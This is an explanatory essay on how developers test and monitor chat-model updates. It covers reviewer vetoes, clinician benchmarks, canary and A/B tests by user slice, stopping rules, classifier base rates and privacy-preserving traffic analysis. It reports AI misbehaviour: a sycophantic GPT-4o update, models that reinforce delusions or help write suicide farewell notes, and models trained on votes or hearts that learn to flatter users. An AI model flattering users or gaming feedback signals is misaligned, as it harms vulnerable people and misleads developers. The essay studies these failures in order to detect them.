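The case against a veto begins with numbers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) puts the Model Behavior team at roughly 14 researchers. Suppose each of 14 reviewers has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless update and a 30% chance of objecting to a harmful one, independently of the others:

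| Objections needed to block the launch | Harmless updates blocked | Harmful updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 99% |
| Three | 3% | 84% |

Giving each reviewer a veto would block half of all harmless updates, while requiring three objections works fairly well. But real reviewers aren't independent. They talk to each other, so the developer should collect their judgements before they discuss the model. They may also share tastes. The Model Behavior team had helped change ChatGPT from cautious and robotic to warm and friendly, so its members might be slow to notice excessive warmth. GG reached users in March despite being sycophantic, though it is unclear whether the reviewers missed this or were ignored.

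A threshold of three objections also fails for small slices. If only one of the 14 reviewers speaks Croatian, a fault that appears only in Croatian can't reach it. Fourteen reviewers also can't cover dozens of languages.

A better rule would let any reviewer pause a launch for a day or two by naming a suspected fault and a slice. Other people who know that slice would compare the two versions blind. If they confirmed the fault, the launch would stay blocked unless someone not responsible for the update overruled them in writing. A false alarm would delay the update by a day or two instead of stopping it. The lone Croatian speaker would have as much power to start an inquiry as anyone else.

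Who the reviewers report to also matters. In August 2025, OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team into Post Training, the group that makes the updates. According to The Next Web, when OpenAI similarly merged its safety and research staff in 2026, the company argued that safety staff inside research can influence a model from the start instead of acting as a final checkpoint, while critics worried that they would be less independent. Early access probably helps reviewers find faults too, but it is harder for them to block a launch that their own manager wants.

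### How often experts agree

An expert's veto is most useful if other experts would object to the same things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The team used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to generate 360 replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every reply on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

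The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. The correlation was 0.27 overall and between 0.09 and 0.30 on the individual scales. Values below 0.40 count as poor. Raters disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide and least on those about attention-deficit disorder.

Averaging more experts makes the result more stable. If one expert's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ experts has a reliability of

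$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.27$, it takes the average of nine psychiatrists' ratings to reach a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent. It takes 32 psychiatrists for the scale that rates how clearly a reply states the limits of AI, because $r$ is only 0.087. But Jafari and colleagues argue that such an average may match nobody's clinical judgement. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but different philosophies, with some prioritizing safety, others engagement with the patient, and others cultural context.

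The psychiatrists differed partly in how strictly they rated. On the scale for stating limits, one gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another's ratings were spread over 3, 4 and 5. The paper interprets the stricter psychiatrist's ratings as part of a consistent outlook that included seeing more danger in the replies. This interpretation is uncertain because the rubric defines 5 as the best rating on every scale, while the analysis treats high scores on the two harm scales as more harm.

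Comparing each reviewer's ratings of the two versions removes differences in strictness between reviewers, just as it does for users who vote harshly. If one psychiatrist rates the old and new replies 4 and 3, and another rates them 2 and 1, they agree that the reply got worse by a point. A reviewer who gives nearly everything a 2 will miss many changes, so it's better to ask reviewers directly which reply is better. The study didn't test this approach, which also wouldn't remove disagreements about principle. If an updated model refers people to a crisis line sooner, a psychiatrist who puts safety first may call that an improvement, while one who values engagement may think it ends the conversation too early. The developer should report the disagreement and state in its specification which behaviour it wants.

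Narrower questions seem to help raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a team worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not specialists in the field reached substantial agreement using these criteria. Their agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but raters can agree on a wrong answer. The team plans to use specialists as raters next.

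### Evaluations built with clinicians

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also turned to mental health, where flattering replies can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of models' replies or advised on the standards. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from an October 2025 version of GPT-5 and from earlier models. OpenAI also used automated graders to compare that version with GPT-5 as released in August. These are all the company's own figures:

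| Conversations about | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Desired replies, August to October, judged automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% to 97% |

In the automated results for severe symptoms, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with the clinicians' 39%. The two figures use different baselines and may use different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader is too lenient. But OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its behaviour, so a high score may partly mean that the model has learned the guides. Having clinicians grade a sample of the same replies would show whether they agree with the software.

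The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements. Yes-or-no judgements produce a lot of agreement by chance, so this isn't necessarily better than the result from Jafari and colleagues. If each clinician calls half of the replies undesired, they would agree on 50% by chance, and 74% agreement is 48% of the way from there to perfect agreement. If each calls only a fifth undesired, chance agreement rises to 68%, and 74% is only 19% of the way.

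OpenAI made emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies part of its standard safety tests for future models. Such slices need their own tests because general health benchmarks contain few relevant conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000 in HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark. Of these, 26.8% concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% (about 15 conversations) a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about three) psychosis. The last two groups are far too small to detect a regression in either.

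OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a larger set, built with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the experts came from 22 countries and the set has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute and 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two experts separately wrote criteria worth −10 to 10 points, and a third reviewed them. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support or mental-health questions, but only about conversations that weren't acute.

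Experts wrote the criteria, but OpenAI designed the test, used its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do the grading, and published the scores. The results are useful for comparing versions, but they aren't independent evidence of safety. OpenAI found that its models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an outside check of language models in August 2026. It worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 model variants, and used automated judges to score the conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce had to test the older models through the developers' APIs, so chat app users may have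 had a different experience. It received privileged access and anonymised usage data from some of the companies it tested, but it published the transcripts and a template of its agreements with them.

Digital Trends cites further results from a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. It also said newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

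The faults that remain are less obvious than praising a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed suicide but would still help with creative writing when details suggested that the writing was about the user's own suicide. In a few cases, they helped write farewell notes.

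## Canary cohorts and A/B tests read by slice

Test suites and expert reviewers can only approximate what happens when real people use a model, so developers usually give an update to a small share of users first. They can use a canary cohort to limit harm while they look for faults, or an A/B test to estimate the update's effect.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, calls a canary effectively an A/B test, because both compare people on the new version with people on the old one. *Canary Release* (2014) advises keeping the two apart, because a canary should finish within minutes or hours while an A/B test may need days of data. The comparison is similar, but the decisions are different:

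| | Canary cohort | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is something badly wrong? | How large is the effect, and for whom? |
| Who gets the new version | As few people as will reveal a serious fault | Enough people, chosen at random, for a precise estimate |
| When it ends | At the first credible sign of serious harm, or when such a fault would probably have appeared | On a date or at a sample size fixed in advance |

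In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests. The error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise, so they have to measure the canary and the old version separately. They also have to split each version's results by slice, because a small slice barely affects the canary's own average.

Canaries for chat models can find crashes and blank replies within minutes, but sycophancy goes undetected until someone reads the conversations. A chat model that praises a terrible plan produces no error code, unlike a web server that fails to complete a request. Google recommends running canaries in several stages, starting with a small group and only the clearest signals, such as crashes, then moving to larger groups and subtler measures.

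### How developers draw the cohort

*Canary Release* lists several ways to choose the first users, including a random sample, the company's own employees, people with a certain profile, or one region. Employees can find obvious faults before customers are exposed to them. Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the update's effect. For example, a developer that launches first in New Zealand can't separate the effect of the update from that of being in New Zealand. Comparing the same users before and after the launch is also risky, because people may use the product differently at weekends.

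Developers commonly randomise by putting each user's ID and the test's name through a hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. If the output is a number from 0 to 9,999, giving the new version to users with numbers below 100 creates a 1% cohort. Raising the limit to 500 widens the cohort to 5% without switching anyone already in it back to the old version. The next test has a different name, so it draws a different set of people. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, require assignment to be fast, independent between tests, and consistent when users return or the test grows.

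Developers usually randomise users instead of single messages because one reply affects the next. Nie and colleagues found that their model strongly imitated the style of earlier turns. When they hid emojis from the reward model during training, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. If each message went to a random version, the old version would copy emojis from the new version's replies, and the measured difference would shrink. Developers also couldn't tell which version had brought a user back the following week.

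Developers can't always randomise by user. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that colleagues under one business contract must have the same features, so the developer has to randomise whole contracts. A service that can't recognise returning users may have to randomise requests.

Randomising users also affects the statistics, because one person may react to dozens of replies. Han and colleagues randomised users in their test of a model trained on heart reactions, but calculated significance as if the prompts were independent. Their 28% increase would remain significant even if the true variance were almost nine times their estimate. The 9.7% increase for the moderate version would stop being significant if the variance were 17% above their estimate, so that result is much less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

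### Why a small slice could take 340 days

Suppose a product has 10 million daily users, 0.1% of them write in Croatian, and 2% of users vote on any given day, once each. A 1% cohort then yields

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.02 = 2$$

votes a day from Croatian speakers. Detecting a fall in approval from 90% to 85% takes about 680 votes per version, by the earlier power calculation, so the test would last about 340 days. Comparing the cohort with all the other Croatian speakers would help a little. The control group would then add almost no noise, and about 400 votes, or 200 days, would be enough.

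Even then, waiting wouldn't produce 680 independent votes. The cohort has only about 100 Croatian speakers a day, and if these are always the same people, they would have to cast 6.8 votes each. If $m$ is the number of votes per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's votes, $n$ votes are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 680 votes are worth about 250.

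A stratified sample fixes how many people come from each slice. Taking exactly 1% of Croatian speakers gives 100 people, whereas an ordinary random draw would usually give between 80 and 120. This makes little difference. What helps is taking a larger share of the slice, or measuring something other than votes:

| Method | Croatian speakers who get the new version | Time to 680 observations per version | Main drawback |
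|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in a 1% cohort | 100 | 340 days | Far too slow |
| Votes, with half the slice on each version | 5,000 | 7 days | Exposes 50 times as many people |
| One graded reply per user per day in a 1% cohort | 100 | 7 days | Same 100 people every day |
| Graded conversations with 1,360 recruited speakers | 680 | Depends on recruitment | Recruits may differ from ordinary users |
| Both versions run offline on saved prompts | 0 | Depends on grading | Doesn't show how users respond |

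The second method conflicts with the purpose of a canary. It makes sense only after offline tests and a smaller cohort have ruled out severe faults, and it would make a minority bear a larger share of the risk. For small slices, it's usually better to start with offline tests, then grade replies from a small cohort, and recruit people if the question is how they react.

If a slice makes up a larger share of the cohort than of all users, the developer has to weight it by its true share when calculating the overall average. Taking 20% of Croatian speakers and 1% of everyone else would make Croatian speakers about 2% of the cohort, compared with 0.1% of users.

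### What large services report about user groups

Companies that run many online tests expect effects to differ between groups. According to *A framework for causal segmentation analysis with machine learning* (2021), most product changes at Netflix are liable to affect some segments differently from others. Individual effects can even go in opposite directions, according to *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (2016). In one of that paper's examples, the effect on Android devices dropped sharply in the second week, so a one-week test would have missed the drop.

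Snap runs thousands of tests and often breaks the results down by a preset list that includes country, age, gender and platform. *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)* (Cai and Wang, 2022) calls this practice cumbersome and vulnerable to the experimenter's biases. One alternative is to search many groups while limiting false discoveries. Xie, Chen and Shi built a toolkit for this, described in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018), and Snap has used it on many of its tests.

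LinkedIn went further and acted on the differences. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) compared a single cap for all members with caps that varied by group. One set of caps depended on whether members visited daily, weekly, monthly or hardly ever. Another depended on groups that software had found in earlier data, and this set significantly increased visits while keeping side effects within acceptable limits. A chat developer could similarly keep the old version for a slice that the new one harms, if it can maintain both.

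These studies are about features, not chat models, and mostly measured how much people used a product. Published A/B tests of chat models seldom give results by slice. Nie and colleagues report overall engagement, and OpenAI describes looking at aggregate metrics. Han and colleagues, however, broke down their results by what people used the assistant for, and found that heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

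That breakdown shows where the training had the most effect, but not whether it helped. The model had learned to sound more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. That might be pleasant in casual chat but unhelpful to someone describing a painful relationship, and heart reactions don't distinguish the two cases.

### Measures that the training didn't reward

Votes are weak evidence about a model trained to win them, and return visits are often not independent evidence either. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because hearts predicted retention. When the share of a new user's replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds of the user being active in the second week were 8% higher. Training a model on a signal chosen this way may well increase return visits, whether or not the model becomes more useful.

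Ratings can mislead when replies flatter the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. None of the participant traits the researchers tested significantly changed this effect, so slicing the ratings by those traits would probably not have exposed the sycophancy.

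A developer needs at least one measure that the training did not reward:

| Measure | How to collect it in both groups | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Graded samples | Draw replies at random and hide the version from the graders | Faults the graders share or don't recognise |
| Task success | Check whether the booking exists or the code runs | Conversations with no checkable result |
| Later regret | Ask people a week later whether they would still follow the advice | People who don't answer or don't know they were misled |
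| Complaints | Count written reports per 1,000 users | Harm that users enjoy or never connect to the model |

Regret is hard to find without asking users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that people had acted against their own values under the AI's influence, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said". It found them in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

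At that rate, a cohort of 100,000 people with three conversations a day each would produce about 54 such signs daily. The 100 Croatian speakers in it would produce fewer than two a month. Searching for regret can therefore help compare versions across a whole cohort, but small slices need direct questions or graded samples. *Who's in Charge?* also suggests grading a larger share of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It found moderate or severe potential for distorting people's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of them, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

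These measures remain independent only while nobody trains on them. If the next update uses complaints as a reward signal, the model may learn to discourage complaints, and the developer will need another check.

### Effects that take longer than the test

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, from 15 online platforms and four universities, on how well short tests predict long-term effects. Typical tests last three days to three months. Most participants thought effects seldom change direction later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

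The size of an effect changes more often. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily active users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. This is a novelty effect, in which people respond to a change because it is new. A chat model's new sense of humour could also produce a novelty effect.

Changes to content quality are among the exceptions where effects reverse over time. Facebook once removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery, like clickbait, appeals immediately and may disappoint later. The effects of a vote-trained update could therefore also reverse, though Sigerson and colleagues report no long-term test of one. They also warn that the evidence that reversals are rare is limited,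 partly because companies end tests with very bad early results.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. Throughout the experiment, people felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one and found it more helpful, so a developer using those ratings would have preferred it. But over the three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

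This difference is small, and the team classed the measure as exploratory. Users of the sycophantic AI also spent no less time with other people. Still, surveying only about 390 users per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect this size, which is feasible for a whole cohort but not for a slice of 100 people.

The AIs in the experiment kept no memory between conversations, but many products do. On the first day of an A/B test, the new version uses memories saved while the user was talking to the old one. Its own effects on what the product remembers, and on how much the user relies on it, build up over weeks.

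The best remedy is to keep a small random group on the old version for months after the release. This costs money and withholds improvements from the group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) says that companies selling AI to businesses often can't keep a control group on an old model. Sigerson and colleagues think even a few long tests are worth having, because they show which short-term measures to trust. Simulated users aren't a good substitute because, as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out, the developer must assume both that they respond like people in the short term and that people's short-term responses predict the long term.

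### Daily checks and volunteer testers

Someone should check a canary's results every day, if not every hour, but each additional check makes it more likely that random variation will produce a misleading result. If an update has no effect and the developer tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A developer that keeps checking until a harmful update happens to pass is also more likely to release it.

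The developer can check for harm as often as it likes, using a method designed for repeated checks and accepting some unnecessary pauses. But it should assess only once, at the planned date or sample size, whether the update is good enough to release.

For rare, severe failures, a team can use a simple count and check it after every graded reply. Suppose the old version fails severely in one of every 1,000 replies, and the team will pause the new version if graders find three such failures in its first 500. If the new version fails at the same rate, there's a 1.4% chance of pausing. If its true rate is 1%, the chance is 88%. Checking after every reply doesn't change these probabilities, because the count can't fall once it reaches three.

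Testing on volunteers creates a different problem, because they may not react as other users would. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, for users who want to give direct feedback. Such people are probably more interested in AI than most and know they are using something new. They may notice a strange tone quickly but be less likely to take flattery seriously. Suppose 5% of all users would act on a flattering reply to a bad plan, but only 1% of volunteers would. Even a perfectly randomised test among the volunteers would underestimate the harm by a factor of five.

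Ordinary A/B tests have a milder version of this bias. A one-week test includes every daily user but only about a quarter of the people who visit on one random day a month. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias. It is easier to see when the developer reports results separately for new, occasional and heavy users, grouped by their activity before the test, but learning much about occasional users requires a longer test.

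### Writing a stopping rule for a slice

A stopping rule states what the developer will measure, how large a decline it will accept, how much data it needs, and who decides. It has to do so before the test starts, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a margin that the new version happens to meet. These rules use invented thresholds:

| | Croatian speakers | Users who mention suicide | Failed bookings |
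|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Replies in the wrong language | Severe failures, graded by clinicians | False claims that the booking succeeded |
| Pause if | The rate is clearly above the control group's | Graders find three among the first 500 replies | Checks confirm one |
| Release only if | The data rule out a rise of 2 points | Two or fewer in the first 500, and again in a larger cohort | None occur |
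| Minimum data | 400 replies per version | 500 replies at each stage | 300 failed bookings |
| Who can pause | Software or any engineer on duty | Any clinician or engineer on duty | Software |
| Who can resume | A Croatian-speaking reviewer from outside the update team | The head of safety | An engineer from outside the update team |

The minimum is 300 failed bookings because, if the new version misreported 1% of failed bookings, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no misreports in 300.

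The rule also has to cover slices that never reach the minimum amount of data. The safe default is to keep the old version for such a slice, or to delay the release until offline tests and expert review have covered it.

Google warns that overly strict limits cause false alarms, which may lead engineers to ignore or switch off the canary. It recommends perhaps no more than a dozen metrics. An audit with 200 slices would far exceed that number if every slice had its own automatic stop, so it makes sense to reserve automatic stops for slices where harm would be severe or quick, and to read the others on the planned date.

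*Canary Release* describes a system at IMVU that monitored business metrics and automatically reversed a release after a statistically significant decline. A sycophantic update might raise those metrics, in which case the system would not reverse it. Comparing the canary with a control can also be too narrow. ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's tool tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy. Canaries therefore need absolute limits for the same reason regression suites do.

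### Testing on people who don't know

Someone who asks a chatbot about a break-up has not agreed to try out a personality that its developer suspects may encourage bad decisions. Medical researchers normally have to explain the risks to participants and let them refuse, but developers running A/B tests seldom do this.

Developers can reply that without the test, everyone would get the new version. In the earlier example, a 1% cohort exposes 100,000 people instead of 10 million. This is a good defence of a canary when the developer would otherwise release the update to everyone. It is weaker when the developer tests several candidates to see which is most popular. Testing five on 1% each exposes 500,000 people, and at least 400,000 of them get a version that never launches.

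Users who accept terms of service that allow changes and tests haven't thereby accepted a particular risk, which they can't weigh if nobody tells them about it. Developers also argue that people behave differently when they know they are in a test. That may be a reason not to tell people which version they have, but developers can still offer a visible setting to decline tests and tell participants afterwards what the test changed. People who decline may differ from those who stay, which would make the sample less representative, but that seems acceptable when the change is to how a model responds to personal problems.

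The objection is strongest when the developer already suspects a specific harm and the test can't detect it. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, didn't measure sycophancy. Such a test exposes people to the suspected harm while the developer learns almost nothing about it, so even a small cohort is hard to justify. The developer should first investigate with saved prompts, simulated users and informed adults who can leave at any time. If it still can't explain how the live test would reveal the harm, it shouldn't run the test.

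Leaving vulnerable users out of the cohort protects them only until launch, when they would get a version that nobody had tested on people like them. A service can partly address this with what Google calls traffic teeing, which sends a copy of each live request to the new version and discards its replies. With permission to use the conversations, the service could instead have clinicians grade the new version's replies to people in distress, who would continue to get the old version's replies. This wouldn't show how those people would respond to the new version, so the first live cohort that includes them should still be small, and clinicians should read samples of their conversations each day.

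## Monitoring after release and deciding to roll back

Once an update reaches everyone, the developer can observe situations too rare for any test. Something that happens in one conversation in a million will probably be missing from a suite of 10,000 prompts, but it will come up about ten times a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations.

Live traffic also includes long conversations, where small risks add up. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of encouraging a delusion, a conversation with 100 replies has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one that does. The real risk may be higher, because each reply influences the next. OpenAI has built tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it also says that recognising risks that emerge only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

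### From live traffic to a decision

Suppose a chat product has 10 million daily users, 10,000 of whom write in Croatian, and the developer keeps a random 10% of users on the old version for the first month. Monitoring could then work as follows:

1. Sample traffic. Each day, software draws one reply from each of 500 Croatian speakers on each version, choosing different people the next day. It draws equally large samples from other slices.
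2. Assign slices, using only what the user wrote or chose before the reply.
3. Classify behaviour. A program checks the language of each reply, and an LLM judge answers narrow questions about other behaviours.
4. Compare with the old version. On the first day, 20 of the new version's 500 replies are in the wrong language, compared with 5 of the old version's.
5. Alert someone. This gap is 3.0 standard errors, and a Bonferroni correction for 200 slices requires 3.66. The same result on the second day brings the gap to 4.3, so the system raises an alarm.
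6. Read transcripts. A Croatian speaker checks whether the replies really are wrong, since some users may have asked for a translation into English.
7. Act, for example by returning Croatian speakers to the old version.

Waiting two days is reasonable when the problem is replies in the wrong language, but if replies encourage suicide, a person should read the first few flagged conversations immediately.

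Automated monitoring has caught at least one bad update. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of replies. In its notes, OpenAI doesn't describe the flagged content or say whether it came from one slice.

### Keeping a control group on the old version

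Comparing this week with last week can be misleading, because users and the news change too. Suppose a celebrity's suicide makes many people talk to the chatbot about suicide in the week after a release. The table shows unsafe replies per 100,000 conversations:

| | Week before release | Week after release |
|---|---|---|
| Users kept on the old version | 20 | 32 |
| Users given the new version | 20 | 36 |

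The control group shows that 12 of the 16 additional unsafe replies would have happened without the update. A developer with no control group would blame the update for all 16.

The control group also has to include newcomers. A launch often attracts people who have never used the product, and if they all get the new version, the two groups will contain different kinds of people. Assigning every new account at random avoids this.

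If the control group and the group using the new model get worse together, the new model is probably not the cause. But comparing the groups doesn't show whether the cause is a news event or a fault in something both versions share, such as a server or a safety filter.

A control group creates an ethical problem when the update makes the model safer for people in distress. The developer could give the control group the safety fix immediately and hold back only the other changes, but it would then lose the comparison for conversations about distress.

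### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, along with the effect of an update to GPT-5:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages | Estimated fall in undesired replies in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
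| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

These shares measure signs in conversations, not diagnoses. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One sign of emotional reliance is that someone seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the shares can't be added. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

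Small percentages can still mean many people. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.07% would be 350,000 people a week. Over a year, the share would stay at 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but could reach 3.6% if different people did each week.

The falls in the last column are relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also doesn't mention a control group, so changes in what users wrote could account for part of the improvement.

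The clinicians' comparisons with GPT-4o and the automated scores for the two versions of GPT-5, given earlier, come from deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI says in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it built these tests around cases its existing models didn't handle well. The new version gave undesired replies 8% of the time on the test for severe symptoms, but it therefore doesn't follow that it does so 8% of the time in real conversations involving such symptoms.

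The post doesn't explain how OpenAI estimated the share of affected users from flagged messages. This is difficult because even rare errors add up across a user's messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and a typical user sends 100 messages a week, it would flag about 1% of unaffected users at least once a week. That is 14 times the estimated share of users with signs of psychosis or mania.

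### Why most flags are wrong

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the developer runs it on a million users, 0.07% of whom are true cases. The second row shows what happens if an update raises the number of true cases by half:

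| | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| After the update | 1,050 | 945 | 9,990 | 10,935 |

Only 6% of the flags are correct before the update, and the total rises by 3% after it. The total would rise by the same amount if the share of unaffected users wrongly flagged went from 1% to 1.03%, perhaps because a popular television series led people to discuss psychosis. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

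A second review of the flagged cases makes the change easier to detect. If clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged cases from before the update and 1,000 from after it, they should find about 59 and 86 true cases, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. The developer could instead run a second, equally accurate classifier on the flagged cases. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, 85% of the remaining flags would be correct, and their number would rise by 43% after the update. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a joke about being "manic" could fool both classifiers. Requiring both to flag a case also misses 19% of true cases.

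Reviewing only flagged users can't reveal the cases the classifier missed. In the example, 70 true cases remain among 989,377 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000, so a random sample of those users would be nearly useless. Stratified sampling uses the classifier's score to concentrate reviewers' time where cases are likely, and then scales up what they find:

| Group | Users | Reviewed | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
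|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,623 | 2,000 | 119 | 632 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 969,377 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 692 is close to the true 700, but the zero in the last row is uncertain. Finding no cases in 1,000 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 2,900 more people. If a classifier misses an entire kind of distress, for example because users describe it in Croatian slang, this design might miss it too.

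The developer can also correct the share of flagged users for the classifier's known error rates. If $f$ is the flagged share, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the true share is

$$\frac{f - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

With the figures above, this gives exactly 0.07%. But if the developer assumes a specificity of 99% and it is really 98.9%, the estimate is 0.18%. If it is really 99.1%, the estimate is negative. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million reviewed non-cases, so this correction is better suited to common behaviours. For rare ones, comparison with the control group is more useful, because false flags largely cancel if the classifier makes the same mistakes in both groups.

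### Analysing traffic without reading it

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses language models to do most of the reading. One model summarises each conversation without private details, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, uses a model to describe the rest, and removes any description that still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

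Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it after launching a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. It can also reveal errors in safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared its clusters with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of sexually explicit content.

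The privacy protections tend to remove small groups of conversations. Suppose 0.01% of conversations show signs of mania. A run on 100,000 conversations would include about ten of them, and a system that discards clusters smaller than 50 would drop them even if it grouped them perfectly. A run on a million would include about 100, which is enough only if at least half are in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for rare behaviours and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It also doesn't support analysis by geography, so it couldn't show that replies had become worse in one country.

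For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link results to accounts. A developer could look for harm to small groups in the same way, but those groups would then have less privacy than everyone else.

Google researchers developed a version with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published result. If $x$ and $x'$ are datasets that differ by one conversation, then for any set $E$ of possible outputs,

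$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

where $M$ is the analysis, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. The system adds random noise to the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

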